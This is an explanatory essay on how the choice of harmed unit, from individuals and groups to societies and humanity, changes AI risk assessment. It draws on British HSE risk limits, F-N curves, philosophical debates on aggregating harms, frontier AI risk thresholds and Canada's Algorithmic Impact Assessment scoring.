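# How the choice of harmed unit changes AI risk assessment

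## What a harmed unit is and what depends on it

An AI risk assessment estimates how likely a system is to do harm and how bad the harm would be. Companies make these assessments before they release a system, and regulators use them to decide which systems to restrict. The harmed unit is the entity whose losses an assessment counts. It may be one person, a group, a community, a society, everyone alive, or people not yet born. Two assessors can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is acceptable, because they count different units.

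In an invented example, 400,000 people entitled to a state benefit will apply for it next year, and a screening tool will wrongly refuse 2,000 of them. The agency tolerates an error rate of 1 in 100. The first assessor assesses harm to individuals, finds that an applicant's chance of a wrongful refusal is 1 in 200, and passes the tool. The second assesses harm to groups. The tool will wrongly refuse 800 of the 40,000 applicants from an ethnic minority, or 1 in 50, and 1,200 of the other 360,000, or 1 in 300. A minority applicant therefore runs six times the risk of other applicants and twice the risk the agency tolerates, so the second assessor fails the tool, although the first assessor's arithmetic is also correct.

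### Six units

The person is the smallest unit. An assessor who counts persons asks how likely a given individual is to lose their life, their home, money or a right. A group consists of people who share a trait such as sex, ethnicity or age, whether or not they live or act together; the 40,000 minority applicants may never have met. Harm to a group often appears as a difference between two rates, so the assessor needs other people to compare the group with. A place, a culture or a set of institutions connects the members of a community, and they can lose something they hold in common, such as clean air in their neighbourhood or a local language.

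Societal harm is damage to an interest that everyone in a society shares, such as fair elections or the rule of law, and it is more than the sum of personal losses. Humanity means everyone alive now, about 8 billion people. Future generations are the people not yet born. They are difficult to treat as a harmed unit because the worst thing that could happen to them is never to exist, and philosophers disagree about whether that harms anyone.

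Descriptions of AI risks have typically dealt with the smaller units, individuals and particular demographic groups, according to Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, a study of the chains of firms that supply AI systems. One explanation comes from a Kennedy School paper quoted in *What does safe responsible AI really mean*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. According to that paper, frameworks like the EU's AI Act draw heavily on the rules for medical and behavioural research on human subjects, which paid far more attention to the individual than to "groups, societies, or humanity". A research ethics committee protects named volunteers, but the developer of a widely used AI system often doesn't know whom it affects, and some of those people never use it.

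The harmed unit is separate from the type of harm. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (2022) describes four categories of harm, including loss of liberty, and finds each at both the individual and the societal level. A man jailed for a week after a false face match loses his liberty as an individual. Cameras that follow everyone through a city reduce liberty for the whole society, including residents whom the police never stop. Hopkins and colleagues similarly take one cause of harm, such as false content or biased decisions, and list its consequences for individuals, organisations and whole systems.

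The number of people affected also does not determine the harmed unit. Sixty deaths scattered among a chatbot's users are harms to sixty individuals, who may have had no trait or place in common. A village of 300 people that loses its only well is harmed as a community.

One system can also harm several units at once, as in the Dutch childcare-benefits affair, a real case similar to the invented one above. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) describes how journalists discovered in 2018 that the Dutch tax authority's risk model had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The authority stopped their payments and many fell into debt, a loss that each household could document. The model also treated a second nationality as a sign of risk, so the accusations fell disproportionately on immigrant families. Repaying every household would settle the financial harm but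 leave open whether the state had treated immigrants as equals.

### Threshold, aggregation and prioritisation

*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) summarises five tasks that the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin name for any risk-based regulator. The regulator must identify who or what is at risk, decide how much risk is tolerable, assess the risk, categorise it, and tie the categories to institutions and resources. Fry adds that regulators make these decisions even when they do not fully acknowledge them. The first task is the choice of harmed unit, which shapes the other four through three operations.

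The severity threshold is the amount of harm at which a rule or policy requires action. The agency's limit, an error rate of 1 in 100, is one example. The benefits tool is above or below this limit depending on whose error rate the assessor uses, because the wording of the limit leaves out the unit.

Aggregation means adding the harms of different people, or of different times, into one total. The total of 2,000 refusals does not show the sixfold gap, and it could hide a far larger one. If refusals in the minority rose from 800 to 2,800, or 7 in 100, while the others stayed at 1,200, the total would be 4,000 and the overall rate exactly 1 in 100, still within the limit. The majority dominates the average because it makes up nine-tenths of the applicants. Fry argues that the notion of risk carries judgements about whose interests matter most, to the disadvantage of marginalised people. That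 is a strong claim about risk regulation in general, but the benefits case shows one way this can happen without any ill will, through the choice of denominator.

Prioritisation means ranking risks to decide which gets attention and money first. Say the agency can afford one of two repairs. The first would prevent 700 wrongful refusals a year, all among the majority, and the second would prevent 500, all in the minority. An assessor who counts persons chooses the first repair, which leaves the minority with a refusal rate about fourteen times everyone else's. An assessor who counts groups chooses the second, which reduces the gap to a little over two to one but allows 200 more wrongful refusals a year. More data about the tool would not resolve their disagreement, because it is about what the agency owes to whom.

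### Sums of persons, and losses that are not sums

The 800 refusals are a total across individuals. An assessor can calculate even the gap between the two rates from individual records by sorting them by ethnicity. With units like this, an assessor who starts from individuals and has enough data will eventually find the larger harm.

A stolen election is a different kind of harm. Two elections could put the same party into office, lead to the same policies and disappoint the same number of voters, even if officials counted the votes honestly in one and falsified the count in the other. (An honest count can also disappoint a majority when several parties compete.) Individuals lose the same in both cases, but the citizens of the country with the falsified count did not choose their government, whether or not they like the result. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the Individual*, calls societal harm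 "not reducible" to harm to individuals or collectives.

An assessor can express the loss of an honest election result as a loss to individual citizens, but doing so adds no information about how bad the loss is. Every citizen had a share in choosing the government, so the assessor could put a value on one share and multiply it by the number of citizens. But while a single citizen can lose a vote, only all of them together can lose an honest result, and nobody can observe what one share of it is worth. The assessor would have to value the whole election first and divide by the number of citizens, so multiplying again would only return the original figure.

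Extinction includes both harms that can be added up across individuals and harms that such a sum leaves out. Eight billion deaths would be the largest possible sum, but it would not include the end of every institution or the loss of every generation that would have followed.

### Five invented harms

The following five cases are all invented, with round numbers for easy arithmetic. The first is the benefits tool from above.

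| Invented harm | Who is exposed | Total | Yearly chance for one exposed person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A benefits tool wrongly refuses eligible applicants | 400,000 applicants a year, 40,000 of them in a minority | 2,000 refusals a year: 800 in the minority, 1,200 among others | 1 in 200 overall; 1 in 50 in the minority, 1 in 300 for others |
| A chatbot contributes to separate deaths | 100 million users | 60 deaths a year | About 1 in 1.7 million |
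| Turbines that power a data centre pollute the air | 20,000 neighbours | 0.5 expected deaths a year | 1 in 40,000 |
| A campaign run with AI makes 25,000 people switch their vote | The electorate, in a contest decided by 20,000 votes | One changed result, no deaths | None |
| A catastrophe kills everyone | 8 billion people | 800,000 expected deaths a year | 1 in 10,000 |

An expected death is an average, so half an expected death a year means about one death every two years. No single year would have the 800,000 deaths in the last row, which is the average of 9,999 years in which nobody dies and one in which 8 billion people do. In the election, if all 25,000 voters switched from the eventual loser to the eventual winner, the campaign shifted the margin by 50,000, because each switch took a vote from one side and gave it to the other. Without the campaign, the loser would have won by 30,000.

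By total deaths, extinction is the worst of the three lethal cases, followed by the chatbot and then the turbines, and the chatbot is 120 times as bad as the turbines. By the risk to one exposed person, the turbines are about 40 times as bad as the chatbot. A regulator who acts when anyone's yearly risk of death exceeds 1 in 100,000, much as safety regulators set limits for hazardous plants, would act on the turbines but not the chatbot. A regulator who acts at ten expected deaths a year would do the reverse. Extinction exceeds both thresholds if the 1 in 10,000 estimate is right, but no record of past accidents can confirm a probability like that.

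The per-person figure depends on who counts as exposed. The turbines' half a death falls on 20,000 neighbours. Averaging it over a metropolitan area of a million people lowers the risk per person to 1 in 2 million, slightly below the chatbot's, although the neighbours' exposure hasn't changed. An assessor who takes the neighbourhood as the unit has a reason to draw the boundary tightly, because a larger unit hides the neighbours' higher risk in the average, as happened with the minority applicants.

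The benefits tool does not appear on a list ranked by deaths. To place it there, an assessor must decide how many wrongful refusals weigh as much as one death. At 1,000 refusals to a death, the tool's harm is equivalent to two deaths a year, which ranks it between the chatbot and the turbines. At 20 to a death, it is equivalent to 100 deaths a year and ranks above the chatbot. An assessor who counts groups doesn't need this conversion and can rank the tool first, since it is the only one of the five with a known gap between groups.

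The election scores zero on any count of deaths or injuries, however precise. If the unit is societies, the election counts for much more and extinction for surprisingly little. With roughly 200 countries, a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 amounts to an expected loss of 0.02 societies a year, while the campaign has certainly deprived one society of an honest result. Anyone who thinks a stolen election destroys more than a fiftieth of what makes a society worth having would then rank the election above the extinction risk. Few people would accept that ranking, because most also count the 8 billion people who would die. Counting future generations puts extinction further ahead, by an amount nobody can state without assuming how long humanity would otherwise last.

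### Taxonomies that list the units

Several published frameworks classify AI harms by who suffers them. They are useful for getting assessors to look beyond the individual user, but most don't cover trade-offs between harms to different parties.

Hoffmann and Frase wrote their framework for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. It requires four elements for an AI harm: an entity, a harm or potential harm to that entity, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The entity can be a person, a group, a company, a place, a government agency or the natural environment. When they apply the framework to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports, the test varies with the type of harm. Tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, must fall on a specific entity that someone could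 in principle identify. For intangible harm, such as discrimination, a description of the group is enough, for example people whose names suggested they were Black and brought up more advertisements for criminal-record checks. Hoffmann and Frase leave the severity and spread of harm to future work, so the framework cannot be used to decide whether 800 refusals in a minority outweigh 1,200 elsewhere.

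*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) goes further towards guiding decisions. The profile, from the University of California, Berkeley, adapts the US government's voluntary framework for AI risk to developers of the largest models. Barrett and colleagues ask developers to identify foreseeable impacts on individuals, groups and society, estimate the likelihood and magnitude of each, and set thresholds for unacceptable risk. They also link these units, observing that some risks to individuals or groups become catastrophic "via accumulation or correlation of risks across individuals". A biased model that makes the same mistake in every hospital would be an example. The profile lists factors that make an impact worse, including correlated bias and damage to democratic processes, and mentions that a future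 version may provide a scoring system. It gives no method for weighing harm to one unit against harm to another, so two developers could follow it faithfully and rank the five invented harms differently.

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) takes 816 expert annotations of AI incidents, each of which links a category of harm to one of nine kinds of victim, and ranks the victims by severity. Artists and content creators rank lowest at 1, workers are at 5, vulnerable groups at 7, government at 8 and the general public highest at 9. Each category of harm then gets a score between 0 and 1. The score is defined as the area under a curve, but it can be calculated by subtracting 0.5 from the average rank of the category's victims and dividing by nine. Political and economic harm scores highest, at 0.85, because its victims have an average rank just above 8. Financial and business harm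 scores lowest, at 0.51.

The scores depend heavily on the order in which victims are ranked. Reversing the order turns every score into one minus its old value. Political and economic harm then falls from first place to last, with a score of 0.15, while financial and business harm rises from last place to first. Vei and colleagues also report that, over all possible orders, the score for political and economic harm can range from 0.13 to 0.86. They still call the method robust, because the ranking of harms barely changed when they randomly swapped neighbouring victims up to five times. That test covers small disagreements about the order, but it doesn't cover an assessor who reasonably thinks that harm to an identifiable worker should come before a diffuse harm to the public. Vei and colleagues label their order as illustrative and invite users to supply their own, which leaves users to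 decide the trade-off between units.

The follow-up study, *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026), analyses 1,498 incidents from a tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which rates the severity of each incident on ten types of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy. Environmental harm now scores among the highest, together with damage to infrastructure and property, physical harm and harm to democracy. Because the data and the index also differ from those of 2025, the change of unit alone may not explain the new ranking. The tracker records the alleged victims of each incident and has fields for the number of people, but the study uses neither in its scores. Unless the people who rated severity took the victims into account, an injury to one person and an injury to a whole town can enter the calculation as the same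 number.

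## Hazardous plants: one person's risk and the risk of many deaths at once

Safety regulators had to choose a harmed unit long before anyone assessed AI. A chemical works or nuclear power station exposes its neighbours to a small danger every year, and a single accident there could kill many people. Regulators in Britain and the Netherlands set separate numerical limits, one on the danger to any single neighbour and one on how often an accident may kill many people.

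### Why one limit was not enough

Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who moved from the Manhattan Project to commercial nuclear power, noticed that people judge technology by its danger to an individual and its danger to society, two standards that often conflict. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) credits Starr with the first formal frameworks for analysing such risks. The two standards became official policy in Britain after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the industrial safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of "individual and social risk". HSE did so in 1988 and explained its reasoning most fully in the revised edition, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992).

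Individual risk is the yearly chance that a hazard kills one particular exposed person. To estimate it, engineers work out how often each kind of failure would happen, how far the gas or radiation would spread, and what it would do to somebody at a given spot. They then add up the chances of death from all the failures. The estimate also depends on who counts as exposed. HSE observes, for example, that a national average risk of dying while hang-gliding is meaningless.

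A large accident also does damage that a figure for one person's risk leaves out. The Chernobyl accident disrupted a whole district, cut electricity production and frightened people in other countries. Such accidents raise questions of public accountability that the same number of scattered deaths rarely raises. Ideally, HSE would have put a price on all these harms and multiplied each cost by its probability, but it had no agreed conventions for this. It instead estimated the chance that one accident kills a given number of people. Engineers call this "societal risk", but "multiple-fatality risk" is a better name because the calculation counts only deaths, as a proxy for the other harms.

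Two identical plants can pose the same risk to each neighbour but differ in how many people they could kill at once. Suppose that each plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of an explosion that would kill everyone within a kilometre. One plant has 100 people living that close, and the other has 10,000. Every neighbour runs the same individual risk, but an explosion would kill 100 people at the first plant and 10,000 at the second.

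### The British figures

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the nuclear approach to other industries. For a member of the public on whom others impose a risk, the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year. HSE regards a higher risk as unacceptable in all but exceptional cases, whatever the benefits. Below 1 in a million a year, the risk is "broadly acceptable", and regulators don't usually press for further reductions. Between the two figures, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means taking each further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

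HSE describes the upper limit as a matter of equity, since it gives everyone the same minimum protection. In the middle band, the comparison of costs and benefits matters more, and its result depends partly on how many people a precaution would protect. Even the rule for individuals therefore involves some adding up of effects across people.

Under the criterion for multiple deaths, an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to residents there, and ministers decided that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

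Assessors apply the individual limits to a hypothetical person with a fixed pattern of exposure, such as the resident closest to the plant. This prevents an employer from lowering the calculated risk by replacing workers every few months. But an average can still hide higher risks to some people. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year, which is below the acceptable level. HSE still tightened enforcement because the risk was concentrated among tenants, many of them young, whose landlords skipped safety checks.

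These numbers are political judgements, and the British government is reconsidering how regulators use them. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, a review for ministers, describes how the nuclear regulator converts a risk of 1 in a million into a radiation dose. On the standard assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, the result is 0.02 millisieverts a year, less than a hundredth of what the average UK resident already receives. The review calls this overly conservative and recommends that the government itself define tolerable risk. Ministers published their response in March 2026 and told Parliament that an independent panel would review how regulators interpret the framework.

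### The F-N curve

Engineers show accidents of every size on an F-N curve, which plots the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. For example, a plant might have a fire that kills 10 people once every 1,000 years on average, and an explosion that kills 100 once every 100,000 years. F is then 0.00101 a year at 10 deaths, which counts both accidents, and 0.00001 a year at 100 deaths, which counts only the explosion.

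Both axes usually have logarithmic scales, so a limit of the form F = C/N^a is a straight line with a slope of minus a. HSE gives a single point and no slope. The simplest line through that point is F = 0.01/N, which has a slope of minus one, so an accident ten times as large must be ten times as rare. The Dutch guide value for hazardous plants is F = 10^-3/N², which has a slope of minus two, so an accident ten times as large must be a hundred times as rare.

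| Deaths in one accident | Slope minus one through the British point | Dutch guide value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 2.5 million a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 1 billion a year |

With a slope of minus one, the limit allows as many expected deaths from accidents that kill between 10 and 100 people as from those that kill between 100 and 1,000, about 0.023 a year in each case. The Dutch line allows only a tenth as many from the larger accidents as from the smaller ones. The steeper slope therefore gives each death more weight when many people die together. According to *How safe is safe enough?*, however, Dutch cost-benefit analyses for flood defences count every death equally, no matter how many people drown at once.

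The same work argues that calling for uniform multiple-fatality limits confuses equity with efficiency. A uniform individual limit protects every neighbour equally, but a uniform F-N line gives every site the same allowance, whether it makes vaccines or fireworks. A country with twenty sites at the limit therefore faces twenty times the danger of a country with one. How much such a line protects a society depends on where the regulator draws the boundary of a site.

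### Three sample harms under both limits

The chatbot's 60 deaths a year amount to an annual risk of 6 in 10 million per user, which is below the broadly acceptable level. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook page, calculates that constant exposure to even a 1 in a million annual risk shortens life by about a day. The deaths also happen separately, so the 50-death criterion doesn't apply. The chatbot therefore passes both tests, although it contributes to more deaths every year than an accident that HSE would tolerate only once in 5,000 years.

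It might not pass if the assessor chose a different hypothetical person. If all 60 deaths occurred among 500,000 users in acute distress, their yearly risk would be about 1 in 8,300, which is over the limit.

Each neighbour of the turbines runs a risk of 2.5 in 100,000 a year, which over a lifetime would reduce each neighbour's life expectancy by roughly a month. The risk is a quarter of the limit and 25 times the acceptable level, so it falls in the middle band, where the operator would have to look for reasonable precautions. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million, so filters that prevented the turbines' half a death a year would be worth £500,000 annually, and more under the rule on gross disproportion. HSE also normally advises against new housing where the risk exceeds 1 in 100,000 a year, so it could oppose new homes beside turbines that it allowed to keep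 running. The standard for new housing is stricter because refusing planning permission costs much less than altering an existing plant.

The sample extinction risk, at 1 in 10,000 a year, is exactly at the individual limit. For any one person, it is no worse than living beside a plant whose danger is just tolerable. However, the line F = 0.01/N allows an accident that kills 8 billion people only about once in 800 billion years, and the sample risk is about 80 million times that frequency.

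That factor comes from extending a line across eight powers of ten from a judgement about 50 deaths on the Thames, a use HSE never endorsed. Taken literally, the British criterion would make the extinction risk tolerable, because 1 in 10,000 is half the limit of 1 in 5,000, and that limit is the same for 50 deaths as for 8 billion. But the extinction risk would fail under almost any line that slopes downwards, because the permitted frequency would only have to fall by a little more than half between 50 deaths and 8 billion.

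### Whether deaths add up

The individual limit applies to each person's risk separately, while the F-N line depends on how many people could die at once. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek argued against giving moral weight to the number of people. He imagined a supply of medicine that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. He proposed tossing a coin, because each of the five would lose only their own life and nobody would suffer five deaths. T. M. Scanlon replied with a case in which a rescuer can save either one person or another. If a third person joins one side and the rescuer still tosses a coin, the third person's life has made no difference to the decision, and that person can reasonably object.

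Scanlon let numbers break ties but rejected adding up small harms. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he imagines Jones trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, with heavy equipment on his arm, receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon says that the station must free Jones at once, however many millions are watching, because no single viewer's complaint comes close to his.

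Alastair Norcross defended adding up small harms in *Comparing Harms* (1997). A lower national speed limit would save lives and delay millions of drivers by a few minutes each, yet few people think a government is wrong not to impose one. If so, most of us already let many small conveniences outweigh some deaths. This case is awkward for anyone who sides with Jones, and it closely resembles the regulator's problem in the middle band.

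In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), Alex Voorhoeve proposes a position between these two. Lesser harms may be added up against a greater one only if each is serious enough to be relevant to it. A lesser harm is relevant if a person facing it could permissibly avoid it instead of saving a stranger from the greater one. Someone might be allowed to save their own legs rather than a stranger's life, but not to avoid a headache, so enough lost legs can outweigh a death but no number of headaches can. The chatbot's 60 deaths still add up, and whether 2,000 wrongful refusals of benefit count against them depends on whether a refusal means a late payment or an eviction. However, adding an option can change which claims are relevant, and so reverse the ranking of two existing options. Voorhoeve accepts this, but a regulator who has to rank a long list of risks would find it hard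 to work with.

The speed limit in Norcross's example can also be judged before or after someone dies. Beforehand (ex ante), a driver can regard the time she saves every day as worth a tiny chance of death. Once somebody has died (ex post), that person's complaint is about losing a life. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), argues for judging such policies by each person's prospects beforehand. In one of his cases, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. One vaccine saves all of them but leaves each with a permanent disability in one leg. The other gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete protection and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Frick thinks it is permissible for doctors to use the riskier vaccine, even though about 1,000 children will die, because it gives every child the better prospect.

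One objection is that a lottery to choose victims for lethal medical experiments might also improve everyone's prospects. Frick answers that each step must be justifiable, when it is taken, to the people it affects, and once the lottery has picked a victim, nobody can justify the experiment to that person. Frick concedes that the view favours rescuing one trapped miner over safety equipment that would save more miners on average, but says other moral reasons can override it in that case.

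HSE's individual limit is an ex ante rule. It passes the chatbot because each user's prospects are good, whereas an ex post critic would object that 60 people die. Ex ante, a 1 in 10,000 chance that everyone dies is the same for each individual as a hazard that kills 800,000 scattered people every year. Ex post, the scattered deaths may even look more urgent, because some people are certain to die, while the extinction risk will most likely kill nobody. Comparing individuals one by one therefore doesn't explain why a limit should become stricter as N grows. HSE's own explanation, that large accidents damage more than the people they kill, is much better, and it applies most strongly to a catastrophe that leaves no society behind.

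### Proposals for AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, examined how AI developers could borrow these methods, including individual limits and F-N diagrams. A risk threshold is a limit on the risk itself, such as a maximum rise, in percentage points, in the likelihood of criminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage. A capability threshold is an ability that a model must not have without extra safeguards. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to apply reliably. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They think regulators should ultimately set the risk thresholds, as with hazardous plants.

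F-N curves are harder to estimate for AI than for a plant, because engineers can look up how often a pump or valve has failed, but no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes. *Dark Speculation* (2025) uses a model from insurance, in which harmful events arrive at random at some average yearly rate and vary in size. This is enough to draw an F-N curve, since F at N is the yearly rate multiplied by the chance that an event kills N people or more. If there is one event every two years on average, and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing at least 50 people, F is 1 in 10,000 a year, half the British limit. But analysts must first think of the possible events, and a curve that leaves out a whole type of accident will understate the risk.

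Some researchers have proposed limits for extinction itself. *Taking control* (2023) recommended that developers of powerful systems show that extinction risk stays below an acceptable threshold. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) reports a figure suggested by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He reasons that if society accepts a 1 in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown a year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. The sample extinction risk is 10,000 to 100,000 times too high by that standard.

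Russell's limit is still at least 800 times more lenient than the extrapolated British line. It sets the acceptable risk of extinction only 10 to 100 times lower than that of a meltdown, although extinction would kill vastly more people. Russell also says that current systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies a yearly extinction risk of around 1 in 1,000. The company leaders in the same article put the chance of catastrophe between 10 and 25 per cent but give no period, so their figures can't be compared directly with a yearly limit. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine these odds. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, still wants companies to calculate them. According to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, he wants them to follow the example of the physicist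 Arthur Compton, who approved the first atomic bomb test after putting the chance of a runaway reaction at slightly under 1 in 3 million.

Companies have mostly adopted capability thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 developers promised to define the point at which severe risks become intolerable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the safety frameworks they have published since as attempts to define that point through capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework zero per cent for quantifying its risk tolerance, because the framework refers only to "severe harm". Another framework, xAI's, specifies a death toll but no probability. The fifty-person threshold in some US state laws also has no probability attached.

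An F-N limit counts only deaths, so even a complete one would miss some losses to society, such as a stolen election. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly criticizes the industry's focus on single catastrophic events and argues that intolerable risks should include large-scale societal ones. Including them would require a severity scale that doesn't depend on deaths, and HSE failed to solve that same accounting problem for Chernobyl.

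Many developers also measure a different quantity from the one HSE limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that they increasingly assess marginal risk, the difference a system makes compared with some baseline, and that they disagree about the baseline. HSE's limit applies to a neighbour's total risk, so small increases can add up to a breach. Suppose a developer instead lets each new model add up to 1 in 100,000 to a person's yearly risk of death, measured against the previous model. After eleven releases that each added the maximum, the person's risk would be over HSE's limit, although every release had passed the developer's test.

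## Canada's impact score and New York City's hiring audit

Most automated decisions about benefits and hiring do not cause deaths, so limits on the risk of death, like HSE's, do not apply to them. Canadian federal officials score a system using a questionnaire, which partly covers what the system could do to an individual. New York City employers must publish a comparison of how often different groups of candidates succeed. Neither measure would clearly show that the sample benefits tool exposes minority applicants to six times the risk of a wrongful refusal.

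### From questionnaire to impact level

Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment if they use software to make administrative decisions about people or to help officials make them. The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, sets the rules. Departments complete the questionnaire when they begin designing a system and again before launching it, then publish the result. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps a department takes to manage the risk.

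The points for the risk answers add up to the raw impact score, which can reach 169. Up to 55 of these points depend on the system's data and up to 52 on its impact. The rest depend on the project's background (22), the system's general features (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). Officials who don't know an answer must choose the option with the fewest points, so a system looks safer when they don't know about a harm.

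The Secretariat describes the tool as covering the rights, health and economic interests of "individuals or communities", but its four impact ratings cover only individuals. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) sets out the revised wording. Officials rate how a decision could affect individuals' rights and freedoms; their equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy; their health and well-being; and their economic interests. Each rating runs from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". Communities come up under consultation, where a department states whether it will consult the "clients or communities" that the system will adversely affect.

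Groups get more attention. Officials answer yes or no to whether they have tested the system on clients who differ in gender, age, race or disability, whether they found differences in performance, and whether they consider those differences justified. The sixfold gap in the sample benefits tool would therefore produce the same "yes" as a gap of one-tenth.

Officials state the proportion of clients to whom they will apply the system, but never have to state how many people a harm could reach. A programme that uses its system on all of its 200 clients is therefore in the top band, while one that uses it on 2 million of its 10 million clients is in the lowest.

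A department can earn up to 77 points for mitigation measures such as consulting clients, checking data for bias, keeping an audit trail and giving people a way to appeal. If it earns at least 80 per cent of those points (62 or more), it deducts 15 per cent from its raw score; otherwise it deducts nothing. For example, a system with a raw score of 95 has 56 per cent of the maximum, which puts it in Level III. The deduction lowers its score to 81, or 48 per cent, which moves it to Level II.

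The level determines what the department must do next. The requirements below come from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and senior officials' accountability, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The type of peer review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level under the amended version.

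| Level | Share of maximum score | Points, roughly | Final decision | Expert review | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little to no impact) | 0–25% | 0–43 | Software may decide alone | None | None |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | 44–85 | Software may decide alone | At least one expert | None |
| III (high) | 51–75% | 86–127 | A human must decide | At least one expert | Head of the department |
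| IV (very high) | 76–100% | 128–169 | A human must decide | At least two experts | Treasury Board |

For systems at Level II or above, the 2023 text also required a public notice, an individual explanation whenever the department denied someone a benefit, and a Gender-based Analysis Plus, the government's standard check for effects on people of different gender, ethnicity, age and so on. A department therefore had to do this check only if its system had already scored above 25 per cent, largely on grounds other than group effects.

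### Where the points come from

Officials in Canada recalculate employment insurance benefits, which support people who have lost their jobs, about 300,000 times a year as new information about claims arrives. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, completed on the previous version of the form, describes a model that picks out old claims whose recalculation would change nothing, so that the department can close them. The department reports that the model identifies such claims accurately 90 per cent of the time. In the worst case, the model marks a claim as "no change" when the claimant should have received more. The system scored 30 points and was rated Level I.

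Eighteen of the 30 points came from the questions about data. The department chose "little to no impact" for all four kinds of harm to individuals. Each of those answers added one point, so together they added four, the same as using data from several sources. The department also answered that its clients were not particularly vulnerable, which is surprising for a benefit that supports people without work. Judging by the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a closely related tool scored only 27 but was placed in Level II, presumably because officials used a version of the form with a lower maximum.

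Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* covers an AI assistant for staff working through a backlog of public servants' pay problems. Mitigation reduced its score from 54 to 46, which is Level II. The department rated the effect on health and well-being as "moderate" because the assistant would spare its staff dull, repetitive work. Although this effect is a benefit, it added a point to the risk score.

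This scoring can give a severe harm to a few people the same total as a mild harm to many. In both assessments, "little to no impact" added one point and "moderate" added two. If each further step adds one more, "very high" adds four. Suppose one system is used to decide which of 200 seriously ill patients get transport to hospital, and a mistake could kill. Officials rate it very high on health and lowest on rights, dignity and economic interests, for a total of seven. Another system delays small tax credits for 4 million people. Officials rate it moderate on dignity, health and economic interests and lowest on rights, which also totals seven.

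Further questions on duration and reversibility would raise the transport system's score. But those points are added to the same total, so the tax system could make up the difference by connecting to more databases. Even full marks for impact don't guarantee a high level. A system with all 52 impact points and none from the other areas would have 31 per cent of the maximum, which is Level II, where software may decide alone. Any real system would also score points in the other areas, but one with full marks for impact would need about 34 of them to reach the level at which a human must decide.

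The score is a poor way to decide which of two systems does more harm. But it is used to determine how much supervision a system needs, and a rough sum may be good enough for that. Because the answers are published, outsiders can also object to a doubtful one about vulnerable clients. The Secretariat's own staff call the assessment a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

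### Scale, scope and reversibility

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, treat separately the factors that the Canadian score adds together. Companies judge the severity of a harm by its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it affects) and how far it can be put right. The UN human rights office's 2012 interpretive guide explains that a harm can be severe on one of these grounds alone, even if it rates low on the others. A wrong decision about patient transport is therefore severe, however few patients it affects, because a death is grave and irreversible. The delayed tax credits may be severe because of their scope.

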